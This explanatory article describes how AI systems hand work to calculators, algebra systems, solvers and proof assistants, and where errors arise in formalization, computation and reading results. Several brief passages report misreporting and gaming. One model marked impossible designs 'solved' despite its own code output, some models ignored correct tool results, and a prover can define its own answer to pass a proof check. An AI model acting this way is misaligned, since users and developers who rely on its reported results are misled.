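# When handing questions to calculators, solvers and algebra systems makes AI answers trustworthy

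## What a symbolic tool contributes to an AI answer

A symbolic tool is a program that computes by fixed exact or logical rules. Examples include pocket calculators, the algebra systems engineers use, the constraint solvers used to plan timetables and design chips, and the software in which mathematicians write proofs for a machine to check. Language models are programs trained on text that produce an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. AI systems built on them now routinely call symbolic tools. The model reads a question in ordinary language, writes an expression or a short program, passes it to the tool and works the output into its reply. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, deployed models often use tools for larger calculations but can still make mistakes.

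An AI reply depends on several steps, and a symbolic tool makes only one of them exact. Builders and users still tend to take that exactness as a reason to believe the reply.

### Kinds of tool

| Tool | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 130 ÷ 48 | 2.708 |
| Computer algebra system | factor x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 | (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) |
| SAT solver | Ann or Ben comes; not both; Ben comes only if Ann does | sat (Ann comes, Ben stays away) |
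| SMT solver | a whole number n with 48n ≥ 130 and n ≤ 2 | unsat |
| Proof assistant | the statement "if 4ⁿ = 64², then n = 6", with a proof | accepted |

A calculator works on numbers and usually rounds. The exact value of 130 ÷ 48 is 65/24, which has a never-ending decimal expansion. A computer algebra system (CAS), such as Mathematica, Maple, SageMath or SymPy, manipulates formulas and can keep the exact fraction. SAT and SMT solvers check whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. SAT solvers handle statements that are true or false, and SMT solvers also handle numbers, strings or arrays. Both return "sat" if the constraints can be met, "unsat" if they cannot, and "unknown" if the solver reaches neither result. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or a program writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks every step.

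A tool is sound if whatever it declares true, proved or impossible really is so. A fault that makes it declare any of these wrongly is a soundness bug. A solver that always returns "unknown" is still sound. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step formal reasoning, relies on a collection of small solvers for derivatives, limits and checking antiderivatives. Each solver is conservative and never reports a proof for an expression outside its range.

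### Why the model's own working is weaker evidence

Some language models now do long arithmetic so well that frequent errors are no longer the reason to give them tools. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207, and all three got every product right. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums should still worry a user, because they were complete answers, well within the allowed length, and looked exactly like the correct ones.

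Column addition applies the same few digit rules at every position, so an argument that the rules are right, and that the program follows them, covers the thousandth digit as well as the first. The evidence for a language model is its success rate on samples, and Mohsenvand proves that samples cannot in general give the same assurance. If each step of a computation may read the steps before it, as happens when a model reasons in writing, then for any finite set of tests there is a possible model that passes them all and goes wrong on a longer run. The theorem does not imply that any particular model will fail.

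Studies of the models' internals have not supplied the missing argument either. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports groups of neurons that each handle one digit position, which resembles a procedure. But it also cites earlier work that found a "bag of heuristics", and other work that found two separate pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of a result and one for its last digit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that further training improved a small Llama model's internal representation of numbers, but its accuracy still collapsed on longer additions.

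The same pattern appears in logic, with larger errors. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) asked eight frontier models whether a statement follows from short programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. The programs contained no recursion or negation. Accuracy fell toward chance beyond ten steps of inference, and the models' written reasoning wrongly described facts as missing. The study capped output at 64,000 tokens (word fragments) for most models, so a higher limit might have helped.

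Such figures go out of date within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three frontier models were given 200 puzzles from each of three sets in April 2026 and solved none. By October, newer models almost always solved hard puzzles of one of those types, Snowflake, though these puzzles came from a different version of the generator. A model's error rate can therefore become very small, perhaps smaller than that of a badly written tool. But that rate is still an estimate from past cases, whereas the rules of a sound tool give a reason to trust its answer in the next case too.

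### From question to answer in words

To answer a question with a tool, an AI translates the question into the tool's input language, runs the tool, and reads the output to write its answer. The translation and the text it produces are both called the formalization. Any of these three steps can go wrong. Educators divide the work in much the same way. The OECD, whose PISA tests compare 15-year-olds across countries, defines mathematical literacy partly as the capacity to "formulate, employ and interpret" mathematics.

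Suppose a model is asked how many 48-seat buses a school needs to move 130 pupils. It writes 130 ÷ 48, and the calculator returns 2.708. The division is correct, but the school can't hire part of a bus. Two buses would carry 96 pupils and leave 34 behind, so the answer is 3. Ordinary rounding also happens to give 3 here, but with 110 pupils the quotient would be 2.29, which rounds to 2 and would leave 14 pupils behind.

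Dividing 130 by 48 gives about 2.708, but whether to round up, round down or keep the fraction depends on the problem. A cable 130 metres long yields two full lengths of 48 metres, while 130 litres shared among 48 people comes to about 2.7 litres each. *Division problems with remainder* (Pacheco-Muñoz, Nava-Lobato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these three treatments of a remainder in a study of Mexican fourth-graders. It also cites an earlier version of the bus problem, from 1983, in which 1,128 soldiers travel 36 to a bus and the typical wrong answer is 31.3 buses.

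A formalization can also be wrong without the tool rejecting it. A formalization is faithful if it means the same as the original question, and an unfaithful one that the tool accepts is a misformalization. For example, the expression 130 ÷ 48 assumes that only pupils travel. Three buses have 144 seats, so up to 14 teachers fit without changing the answer, but a fifteenth makes it 4. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) discusses a classic problem of this kind, which asks how many 1-metre planks Steve can get from four 2.5-metre planks. Multiplication gives 10, but the correct answer is 8 because the half-metre offcuts can't be joined. On 39 such classic problems, where the real-world setting matters or the question makes no sense, GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 80% of the time.

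The boundary between one link and the next is partly a design choice. Instead of dividing 130 by 48, the model could have a solver find the smallest whole number n with 48n ≥ 130. The solver returns 3, which needs almost no interpretation. Whoever reads the question still has to recognize that buses come whole, but that knowledge is now in the formalization, where someone can inspect it before the tool runs.

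Models can also misread a correct result. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes an example from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was doing its own arithmetic. Asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, it correctly computed 737, said that a fraction of a bus is impossible, and "rounded up" to 738. It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was prime.

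That model is old, and a tool would not have helped it. Other models have received a correct result from a tool and still given a different answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied small open models that write and run Python code while they reason. One task was to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18. The study tested four models on four sets of problems, and in every combination, the model had ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of its errors.

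*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports tests on engineering problems with no valid solution, such as a steel beam loaded beyond its collapse point or a disk spinning faster than its bursting speed. Claude Opus 5, using a Python tool, accepted 28 of the impossible designs. In 22 of those replies, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed, but the reply was still marked "solved". Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests without any tool, so the failure is specific to certain models. Developers whose software acts on a "solved" status still need to know whether their model is one of them.

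### How the errors add up

Suppose the formalization is faithful, the tool's output is correct for that formalization, and the reading of the output is right. Then the answer is right. A wrong answer therefore needs at least one failure among the three, and the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances:

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(wrong formalization) + P(wrong tool result) + P(wrong reading)

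The bound does not require the failures to be independent. In a hypothetical example, if the formalization is wrong in 4% of cases, the tool in 0.1% and the reading in 1%, at most 5.1% of answers are wrong. A perfect tool would lower that bound only to 5.0%, while halving the formalization errors would lower it to 3.1%.

The true error rate can be below the upper limit, because several failures may occur in the same answer and some mistakes may not change the result. For example, a model that miscopies 48 seats per bus as 50 gets 2.6 from the calculator but still orders three buses, which is the right number.

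The tool's value depends on how often the model would err without it. If the model did the calculation itself and erred in 10% of cases, the ceiling in the made-up example would be 15%, and the calculator would remove nearly all of the extra 10 percentage points. In Mohsenvand's comparison, Gemini 4 Argon failed on 11 of 20 sums with 1,000 digits, where a calculator for long integers would have helped a great deal. It got all the products right, so a calculator would have changed nothing there.

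Mohsenvand proves a formal version of the bound, for answers that take any number of calls to procedures whose arithmetic carries a guarantee. Each procedure has a table, which in the theorem means the function that the procedure is certified to compute. The theorem has three conditions:

- The input of each call depends only on the results of earlier calls.
- The final answer depends only on the results of the calls.
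- Every call returns what its table gives for the input it received.

Under these conditions,

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(some table wrong) + P(some transcription wrong) + P(combining step wrong)

A table is wrong if it differs from the function the problem requires. Transcription means turning the problem and earlier results into inputs. It corresponds to formalization, and the combining step corresponds to reading. The inequality, which Mohsenvand proved in Lean, holds for any probability distribution over problems.

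The third condition is the hardest to meet, because an ordinary calculator or solver comes with no guarantee that each call returns what it should, and real tools do have soundness bugs. A companion statement in the same work drops this condition and lists a faulty call as a fourth way to fail. For everyday tools, the middle term of the simple bound therefore has to cover both computing the wrong function and computing the right function incorrectly. The second condition points to another source of error. A model with its own mental result in view, like those Xu and colleagues studied, can use that result instead of the tool's, and the resulting error counts against the combining step even if the tool was exact.

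The formal bound counts the chance that some transcription goes wrong, so its transcription term can grow with the number of calls. If an answer takes 20 calls and each transcription goes wrong in 0.5% of cases (again an invented figure), the term can reach 10%. Long derivations create more chances for a slip between calls, even when every call is exact. In Mohsenvand's system, the arithmetic is certified, but the model that turns word problems into calculations still mistranslated about 7% of the problems in a held-out test.

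### What "checked by a tool" can mean

The phrase "checked by a tool" in a reply may mean any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest contribution is evidence that the computation was done. A log records that the calculator received 130 ÷ 48 and returned 2.708. This rules out the possibility that the model made up the number and attributed it to a calculator, but little else.

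A stronger claim is that the output is correct for the formalization. For the bus problem, anyone can confirm this by multiplying 65/24 by 48 and getting 130. Confirming an "unsat" verdict or a long proof takes more work. In each case, the check compares the formal output with the formal input and doesn't involve the original question, such as the one about the school trip.

The person asking wants to know whether the AI answered the original question. Besides a correct calculation, that requires translating the question faithfully into formal terms and interpreting the result correctly. Running the calculator doesn't check either of these steps.

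Proof assistants make the last two claims easy to confuse, because an accepted proof sounds final. *Sage* (2026), a system that turns informal mathematics into Lean, shows two translations of the problem "find n, given that 4ⁿ = 64²". Given a worked solution, the system writes "if 4ⁿ = 64², then n = 6". Without one, it writes that exactly one such n exists. Lean can accept a proof of either. The "exactly one" version is true but doesn't give the value of n, so a reader who sees only the accepted statement doesn't learn the answer. The "if" version names 6 but shows only that no other number works, and it would be just as provable if no number worked at all. Someone has to notice that the question also requires checking that 6 works, which it does, since 4⁶ and 64² are both 4,096.

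## Deciding what to hand to a tool

Anyone building an AI system around a symbolic tool first has to decide what the tool will do. The tool can compute the answer, while the model translates the question and reads the result. Or the model can propose an answer, and the tool only checks it. Checking is often much easier than computing, and the strongest models now use tools mainly to check answers.

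### Finding an answer and checking one

A person who doesn't know a shortcut has to try one divisor after another to split 8,051 into two factors, but can check the claim that 8,051 = 83 × 97 with a single multiplication.

Similarly, integration is harder than its reverse, differentiation. You can differentiate any formula built from standard functions by applying a few rules mechanically, but there is no such short list of rules for finding a function's antiderivative. The general method, developed by the mathematician Robert Risch, is so intricate that algebra systems implement only parts of it and fill the gaps with tables and rules of thumb.

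Take the integral ∫ x⁷ cos(x⁴) dx, an example from Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*. A tool that computes the answer has to find a route to it. One route is to set u = x⁴. Then du = 4x³ dx, so x⁷ dx = ¼ u du, and the integral becomes ¼ ∫ u cos u du. Integration by parts gives ¼(u sin u + cos u), and putting x⁴ back gives

¼(x⁴ sin(x⁴) + cos(x⁴)) + C.

The model can propose an antiderivative of x⁷ cos(x⁴), and the tool can check it by differentiating. The first candidate is ¼x⁴ sin(x⁴). Its derivative is x³ sin(x⁴) + x⁷ cos(x⁴), which exceeds the integrand by x³ sin(x⁴), so the candidate is wrong. The extra term also helps the model correct it. The derivative of ¼cos(x⁴) is −x³ sin(x⁴), so adding ¼cos(x⁴) to the candidate cancels the excess, and the second candidate passes. The check works the same way whether the model found the formula by careful reasoning,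 from memory or by a lucky guess.

Some checks settle less than others:

| Question | Proposed answer | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an antiderivative of x⁷ cos(x⁴) | ¼(x⁴ sin(x⁴) + cos(x⁴)) | Differentiate | Nothing |
| Factor x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 completely | (x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6) | Multiply out | Whether a factor splits further (the second does) |
| Find all roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 | 2 | Substitute | Whether other roots exist (1 and 3 do) |
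| Find the best timetable | A complete timetable | Compare it with every rule | Whether a better one exists |

Substitution can confirm the roots a model proposes, but it can't show that the model found them all. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls this gap the "completeness blind spot". Sometimes one more fact closes it. For example, a cubic has at most three roots, so if three different numbers pass, the list is complete. A claim that no solution exists gives nothing to substitute, so confirming it takes a different kind of certificate.

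### From translators to proposers

The early systems left the computing to the tool, which suited models that could read a problem well but were bad at calculating. In Program-Aided Language Models (PAL), from late 2022, the model writes a program and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, describes systems from 2023 that did the same for logic and planning. Logic-LM and LINC translate a problem into logical expressions for a solver, and LLM+P writes a planning problem in a formal language so that a planner can work out the steps.

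As models improved at mathematics, they could take on more of the search. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) lies halfway between the two designs. A trained model picks the next integration rule, and a symbolic engine applies it. Poor choices may keep the system from reaching a final formula, but any formula it reaches is correct because every rule is correct. *O-Forge* (Khaitan and Ganesh, 2025) goes further. A frontier model supplies ideas for proving inequalities about how fast functions grow, and an algebra system verifies them.

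### Who gains accuracy from a tool

In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) measured how tools affect pure symbol manipulation, with no word problems to misread. They expanded 100 university-level questions into 35,368, for example by replacing numbers with letters or inserting a disguised 1 such as sin²x + cos²x. They tested models that could run code under two instructions, one to use Python and one not to use code.

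GPT-4o, the weakest of these models, more than doubled its score with code, from 16.8% to 35.3%. SymPy alone still scored higher, at 39.2%, when given the formulas directly, though the comparison favors SymPy because the researchers had used algebra systems to validate the original 100 questions. The strongest models did worse with code, some slightly and others clearly. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a plain call to SymPy usually fails on the hardest problems, so a model gains only if it first breaks the problem down. GPT-4o and the algebra systems had each failed on one integral, but GPT-4o solved it when told to simplify the integral by substitution before passing it to Mathematica.

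In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had small and medium-sized models write the whole solution as a SymPy program. The program included assertions, which halt it if a condition fails, and the model could repair its code after an error. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, GPT-5-nano scored 65.0% with this method and 51.7% with the best method that reasoned in prose. Removing the repairs and then the assertions lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Replacing SymPy with ordinary numerical Python lowered it by another 10.2, so exact algebra made the largest difference. On MATH-500, an easier set, the same model scored slightly higher in prose (93.4%) than with SymCode (91.4%).

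The kinds of error changed as well. When GPT-5-nano solved AIME problems in prose, 41.4% of its errors were arithmetic mistakes. When it wrote SymPy programs, 56.2% of its errors came from misinterpreting the problem. It made fewer errors in total with SymPy, so misinterpretations did not necessarily become more common, but they made up most of the errors that remained once the tool did the calculation.

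*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 133 research-level problems from RealMath, a benchmark drawn from recent mathematical papers. Each model tried each problem once without tools and once with up to 15 tool calls, to SageMath or to a service that looks up documentation. All 15 models did better with tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 had the highest score with tools, 75.2%, up from 67.7% without them, a gain of ten problems. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gained 15.3 points on average, and closed frontier models gained 6.5.

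| Study | Model | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalyt and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| | o4-mini | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| Snopov and Magai | Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% |

In both studies, the largest gains went to models that scored low on their own. The results for strong models differed, perhaps because the studies were designed differently. Snopov and Magai kept only problems that looked feasible in SageMath and let the models call it repeatedly. Many ASyMOB problems contain deliberately overcomplicated expressions that are hard for an algebra system to handle. The two conditions in the SageMath study also differed in their prompts and in access to documentation, so SageMath may not account for the whole gain.

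Scoring the answers was also difficult. To compare an answer with the reference, the study's software subtracted one formula from the other and tried to simplify the difference to zero. It failed to match 60.8% of the answers, and a panel of three language models then accepted 30.8% of those, mostly because they were correct in a different form. A difference that simplifies to zero confirms the answer, but the software may fail to reach zero even when the answer is correct. Small gaps between models are also unreliable because the scores depend partly on the panel's judgments.

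Models that scored low without tools didn't always gain much from them. Grok 4.3 scored 39.1% without tools, close to Qwen, but gained only 3.8 points, largely because it kept writing code that SageMath couldn't parse. Kimi made 1,421 tool calls but gained only 1.5 points. The best models, GPT-5.5 and the two Claude Opus models, made far fewer calls and typically finished within three or four rounds. Snopov and Magai conclude that these models used SageMath mainly to check answers they had already reached by reasoning.

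### When checking disrupts the work

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to make models check their own work. The benchmark contains 57 problems, from undergraduate exercises to steps in research papers. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to split each calculation into small steps and verify every step with SymPy. This caught a few mistakes on easy problems, but more often it disrupted the chain of reasoning and made the results worse. On complicated problems, the models struggled to find steps that SymPy could check. The paper gives no figures for the experiment and elsewhere says that the method "barely improved results", so the size of the harm is unknown.

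Four months later, some of the same researchers moved the check to after the solutions were finished. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 complete solutions to each problem. A grading agent based on the same model then scored the solutions that gave different answers, recomputing steps in SymPy where it could. On the 11 research-level problems, a single attempt succeeded 29.3% of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer solved 36.4% of the problems, and choosing by the SymPy-assisted score solved 54.5%. Choosing by the model's score without SymPy solved only 27.3%.

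The difference between 54.5% and 36.4% is only two problems, six solved instead of four. On 14 graduate-level problems, choosing the most common answer got 11 right, while choosing with SymPy's help got 10. The agent also reread the reasoning as it recomputed the steps, so part of its success may have come from the second reading. The model, the number of attempts and the timing of the check had all changed since the first experiment, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered.

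By mid-2026, models had become much better at using tools partway through their work. In Snopov and Magai's study, SageMath raised every model's overall score, but four of the 133 problems were solved only by models working without it. A builder with the budget may still want to get an answer without the tool first, then use the tool to check it.

Belyy and colleagues build their whole process around such checks. Their system takes about 1,500 hard integrals from benchmarks, textbooks and competitions. A model proposes an answer, and an algebra system differentiates it, or compares it with a numerical estimate if the integral is definite. If the check fails, the model tries again with the error as feedback. If that fails too, the model proposes a way to rewrite the integral, and the algebra system confirms that the old and new versions are equal before any attempt to solve the new one.

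One integral that Belyy and colleagues tested was ∫ x³ log(2 + x)³ log(3 + x) dx. The algebra system found no answer and the model's answer was wrong. The model then suggested writing x³ as (x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8, the algebra system confirmed that the two expressions were equal, and the model solved the rewritten integral. Frontier models already did well on the first attempt, but feedback and rewriting still added verified solutions, and rewriting helped models with weaker reasoning more. The researchers estimate that, for 100 integrals, direct attempts with GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $56 and the full procedure, with its extra attempts, costs about $170.

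Combining a model with a tool also helps prove that programs always finish. Panagiotis Manolios and coauthors connected two open-weight models to a theorem prover. The combined system solved 39% more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as the prover's built-in analysis.

### Which parts of a problem suit a tool

A subproblem suits a tool if it is exact (a proposed answer is either right or wrong), closed (the input contains everything needed to find the answer) and fully specified (every symbol has a stated meaning and range).

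One step in a TPBench problem meets all three conditions. For small k and real a, it asks for the leading real term of

−1 + (1 + iak + 59a²k²/15)⁵ · exp(−ak(85ak + 6i)/6).

The leading real term is 793a⁴k⁴/180, because the real k² contributions cancel. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini usually assumed that this term would be proportional to k². When the prompt also told models to write and run SymPy code, they could produce the correct expression.

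Problems that involve searching through many dead ends are good candidates for a solver too. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that solvers helped with hard Zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house and can require trying and abandoning many combinations. Solvers also helped weaker models such as CodeLlama-13B. On shallow word problems, language models already did well without them.

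Another TPBench problem has to be divided between model and tool. The task is to find the "bias" of a simulated field of dark-matter halos, the clumps of matter in which galaxies form. The problem doesn't define its quantities in detail, because cosmologists know what they mean. An algebra system needs those definitions before it can start, and advanced models generally supplied them and set the problem up correctly. SymPy can then do the integrals, which are routine. In the later study by Gao and colleagues, the SymPy check of one solution found an integral that was off by a factor of σ, which made the final result wrong.

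Some mathematics is unsuitable for a tool even when fully specified, because the tool can't represent it. SymPy has no general way to handle the tensors of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory, and the grading agent sometimes marked down correct steps because it couldn't verify them. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also list proofs by induction or contradiction as a poor fit for SymPy. The benefit of using a tool also varies by subject. In the SageMath study, the average gain was 18.7 points in combinatorics but only 2.2 in partial differential equations.

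Judgement and modelling choices belong outside the tool. In the school-bus problem, a calculator can't determine whether teachers are travelling with the pupils. If this is unclear from the question, the system can ask the user, or compute both cases and state the assumption behind each.

### More right answers, or better reasons to believe them

A tool can raise accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It can also provide assurance, a reason to believe a particular answer. Either benefit can come without the other, and the benchmark scores above measure only accuracy.

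Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 integrals right by itself, and a derivative check confirms exactly those 95. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the user now knows which answers to rely on and which five to treat as unsolved, provided the algebra system works correctly and the integrals are the ones the user meant. So a check can be worth running even when the model can do the calculation without a tool.

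The reverse happened in a knot problem from the SageMath study, where the task was to find formulas that hold for a whole family of knots, numbered by p. GPT-5.5 used SageMath to compute a certain quantity for p = 2 to 6. The quantity's largest value was p − 1 each time, and GPT-5.5 conjectured the formula from that pattern. The tool helped the model find an answer it might otherwise have missed. But five exact calculations don't prove a formula for every p, so a user who wants assurance still needs a proof.

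Assertions in a program can give false assurance for a similar reason. As Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues point out, a program that runs without an error proves little if the model wrote weak assertions or put them in code that never runs.

Yin's case studies in mathematics and code generation found no gain in accuracy from adding verification. The failures Yin listed came from what the verifier was given to check. One verifier had passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the model gave it the wrong subproblems, so its results were not evidence about the original question.

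## Translating the question into formal terms

A tool works only from the formalization, so a mistake there can lead to a correct answer to the wrong question.

### The steps and their typical errors

Take this question: "Everyone who works on Sunday gets a bonus. Ana got a bonus. Did she work on Sunday?"

The translator first names the objects and their properties. Here the objects are people, and one of them is Ana. W(x) stands for "x works on Sunday" and B(x) for "x gets a bonus". Logicians call W and B predicates. W already leaves out which Sunday x works.

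The next step is to translate the premises, the facts given in the question. The first sentence becomes ∀x (W(x) → B(x)), meaning "for every x, if x works on Sunday, then x gets a bonus". The second becomes B(Ana). The goal, the statement to settle, is W(Ana).

The translator must also choose what each variable ranges over. Here x ranges over people, perhaps only the staff of one company. In a question about numbers, this choice can change the answer. For the school trip, the smallest n with 48n ≥ 130 is 3 if n must be a whole number, but about 2.708 if n can be any real number.

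Most of the errors in the table below come from a list in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), which is based partly on an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations written by students.

| Step | Error | Intended meaning | Meaning of the formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Wrong predicate | Ana likes Ben | Ana loves Ben |
| | Swapped order | Ana manages Ben | Ben manages Ana |
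| Premises | Wrong connective | Every cook is trained | Everyone is a trained cook |
| | Wrong quantifier | Some guests are late | All guests are late |
| | Wrong direction | If it rains, the match is off | If the match is off, it rains |
| | Wrong scope | Anyone who is ill stays home | If everyone is ill, everyone stays home |
| | Dropped condition | Members over 60 pay half | All members pay half |
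| | Omitted premise | Tom is a cat, and cats are animals | Tom is a cat |
| | Invented premise | Tom is a cat | Tom is a cat, and Tom is hungry |
| | Contradictory premises | Ana worked last Sunday but not this Sunday | Ana worked on Sunday, and Ana did not work on Sunday |
| Goal | Conclusion as premise | Did Ana work on Sunday? | Given that Ana worked on Sunday, did she? |
| | Missing part | Exactly one solution exists | At least one solution exists |
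| Numbers | Wrong number type | 3 − 5 is −2 | 3 − 5 is 0 |

A connective is a word such as "and", "or" or "if". "Every cook is trained" translates to "for every x, if x is a cook, then x is trained". Using "and" instead of "if" would mean that everyone is a trained cook. A quantifier determines whether a claim covers everything or at least one thing, and models can be inconsistent in which one they use. When Kim and colleagues repeated their tests, the sentence "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

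The last row of the table describes real behavior in Lean, where a formula that looks right on paper can compute something else. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Dividing natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2 is also 0.

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this an implementation error. Their scheme for mathematical statements, developed from a review of about 2,000 faulty translations, has 28 categories in three groups. Semantic errors change the mathematical content, for example by adding two functions that the original multiplies. Constraint errors misstate the conditions, such as the allowed values of a variable or the range of a sum. Implementation errors come from the way Lean evaluates an expression.

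### The Sunday bonus in a solver

A solver can test in two runs whether the goal follows from the premises. The first run adds the opposite of the goal, "Ana did not work on Sunday", to the premises. If the solver returns unsat, the premises rule that statement out and the answer is yes. The second run adds the goal itself, and unsat then means the answer is no. If both runs return sat, the premises don't settle the question.

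For Ana alone there are four possible situations:

| Ana worked on Sunday | Ana got a bonus | Possible under "if-then" | Possible under "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

We know that Ana got a bonus. The if-then premise allows both that she worked on Sunday and that she didn't, so both runs return sat (satisfiable). She may have earned the bonus another way, such as by bringing in a new customer, so the right answer is that we can't tell whether she worked on Sunday.

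Now suppose the model writes ∀x (W(x) ↔ B(x)), where ↔ means "if and only if". This rules out a bonus for anyone who didn't work on Sunday. The first run returns unsat, and the system answers yes. The solver's result is correct for that formula, but the answer to the question is wrong. The model would get the same wrong answer by writing the implication backwards, as "everyone with a bonus works on Sunday".

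The mistake is easy to make because people often talk this way. A manager who promises a bonus to Sunday workers may well mean that nobody else will get one. But the question doesn't include that condition, and a system that assumes it should state the assumption.

Contradictory premises are a more serious problem. If the translation also contained "Ana did not get a bonus", no situation would fit the premises, so both runs would return unsat. A system would answer yes if it made only the first run and no if it made only the second.

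An added premise can only rule out situations, so an invented one can turn "can't tell" into a firm answer, as the extra half of "if and only if" does here. Omitting a premise can turn a firm answer into "can't tell", but it can't produce a wrong yes or no. Omissions are therefore the safer error when a solver tests a conclusion, but they are dangerous when it searches for a solution. If the formal version of a timetable problem leaves out the rule that Ana can't work on Mondays, the solver may schedule her on a Monday.

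### Which errors come to light

A formal language rejects text that breaks its rules, such as a formula that uses a name missing from the library or adds a number to a set. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) measured how many errors this catches. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 textbook theorems into Lean. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each translation meant the same as a reference version, or would once its formal mistakes were fixed.

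| | Right meaning | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepted the statement | 95 | 16 |
| Lean rejected the statement | 61 | 14 |

Most of the statements that Lean rejected had the right meaning. Of the 111 it accepted, 16 (14%) had the wrong meaning. When the model could retry up to three times with Lean's error messages, Lean accepted 141 statements, and only 10 had the wrong meaning. But 8 of the 10 were new errors, including 3 in theorems that the model had translated correctly without retries. Lean's messages can help the model repair the form of a statement, but they don't show whether the repaired version still has the same meaning.

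The other two apparent errors were faults in the reference versions. One theorem is that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never a whole number. The reference version instead added the same fraction, 1/(n + 2), n times, while the model translated the theorem faithfully.

The *FormalRx* study also indicates that a formal language catches few errors. To produce training data, the study used Claude Sonnet 4 to insert errors into correct Lean statements. Lean accepted 80% of the 70,832 corrupted versions. It rejected the rest mainly because of outdated syntax and clashing definitions, not because of the inserted errors.

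A model trained on these data scored 0.88 out of 1 at telling faithful statements from unfaithful ones and 0.71 at naming the type of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 0.88 at detection but only 0.48 at naming the type. On a separate set of naturally occurring errors, the trained model's detection score fell to 0.60.

Some errors show up later because they make a statement false. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard's misstated version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, so the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will reject any attempted proof.

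Failure to find a proof only hints that something is wrong with a formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A counterexample such as a = b = c = 0 proves that a formal version allowing zero is false.

A statement that is too weak gives no such warning. Suppose the translation covered only n = 4. That case has been known to be true for centuries and is far easier to prove than the full theorem. Lean would accept a proof of it just as it would accept a proof of the theorem the user wanted.

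Both kinds of mistake occur in test sets written by people. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes examples from a widely used set of competition problems in Lean. A missing pair of parentheses made one problem impossible to prove. Another problem had three extra premises, each stating that some expression was not zero. The original 1990 competition problem did not include these premises, and the theorem holds without them, but they let a prover skip several steps.

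*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists defects in formal versions of open problems, many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős Problem 507 concerns the smallest area of a triangle with corners at three distinct points. The formal version allowed repeated corners, which give a triangle of area zero, and used signed areas, which can be negative. The paper also warns about answers that a prover can fill in itself. If the task is to prove "the maximum is A" and the prover may define A, it can define A as "the maximum" and produce a valid proof that contains no answer.

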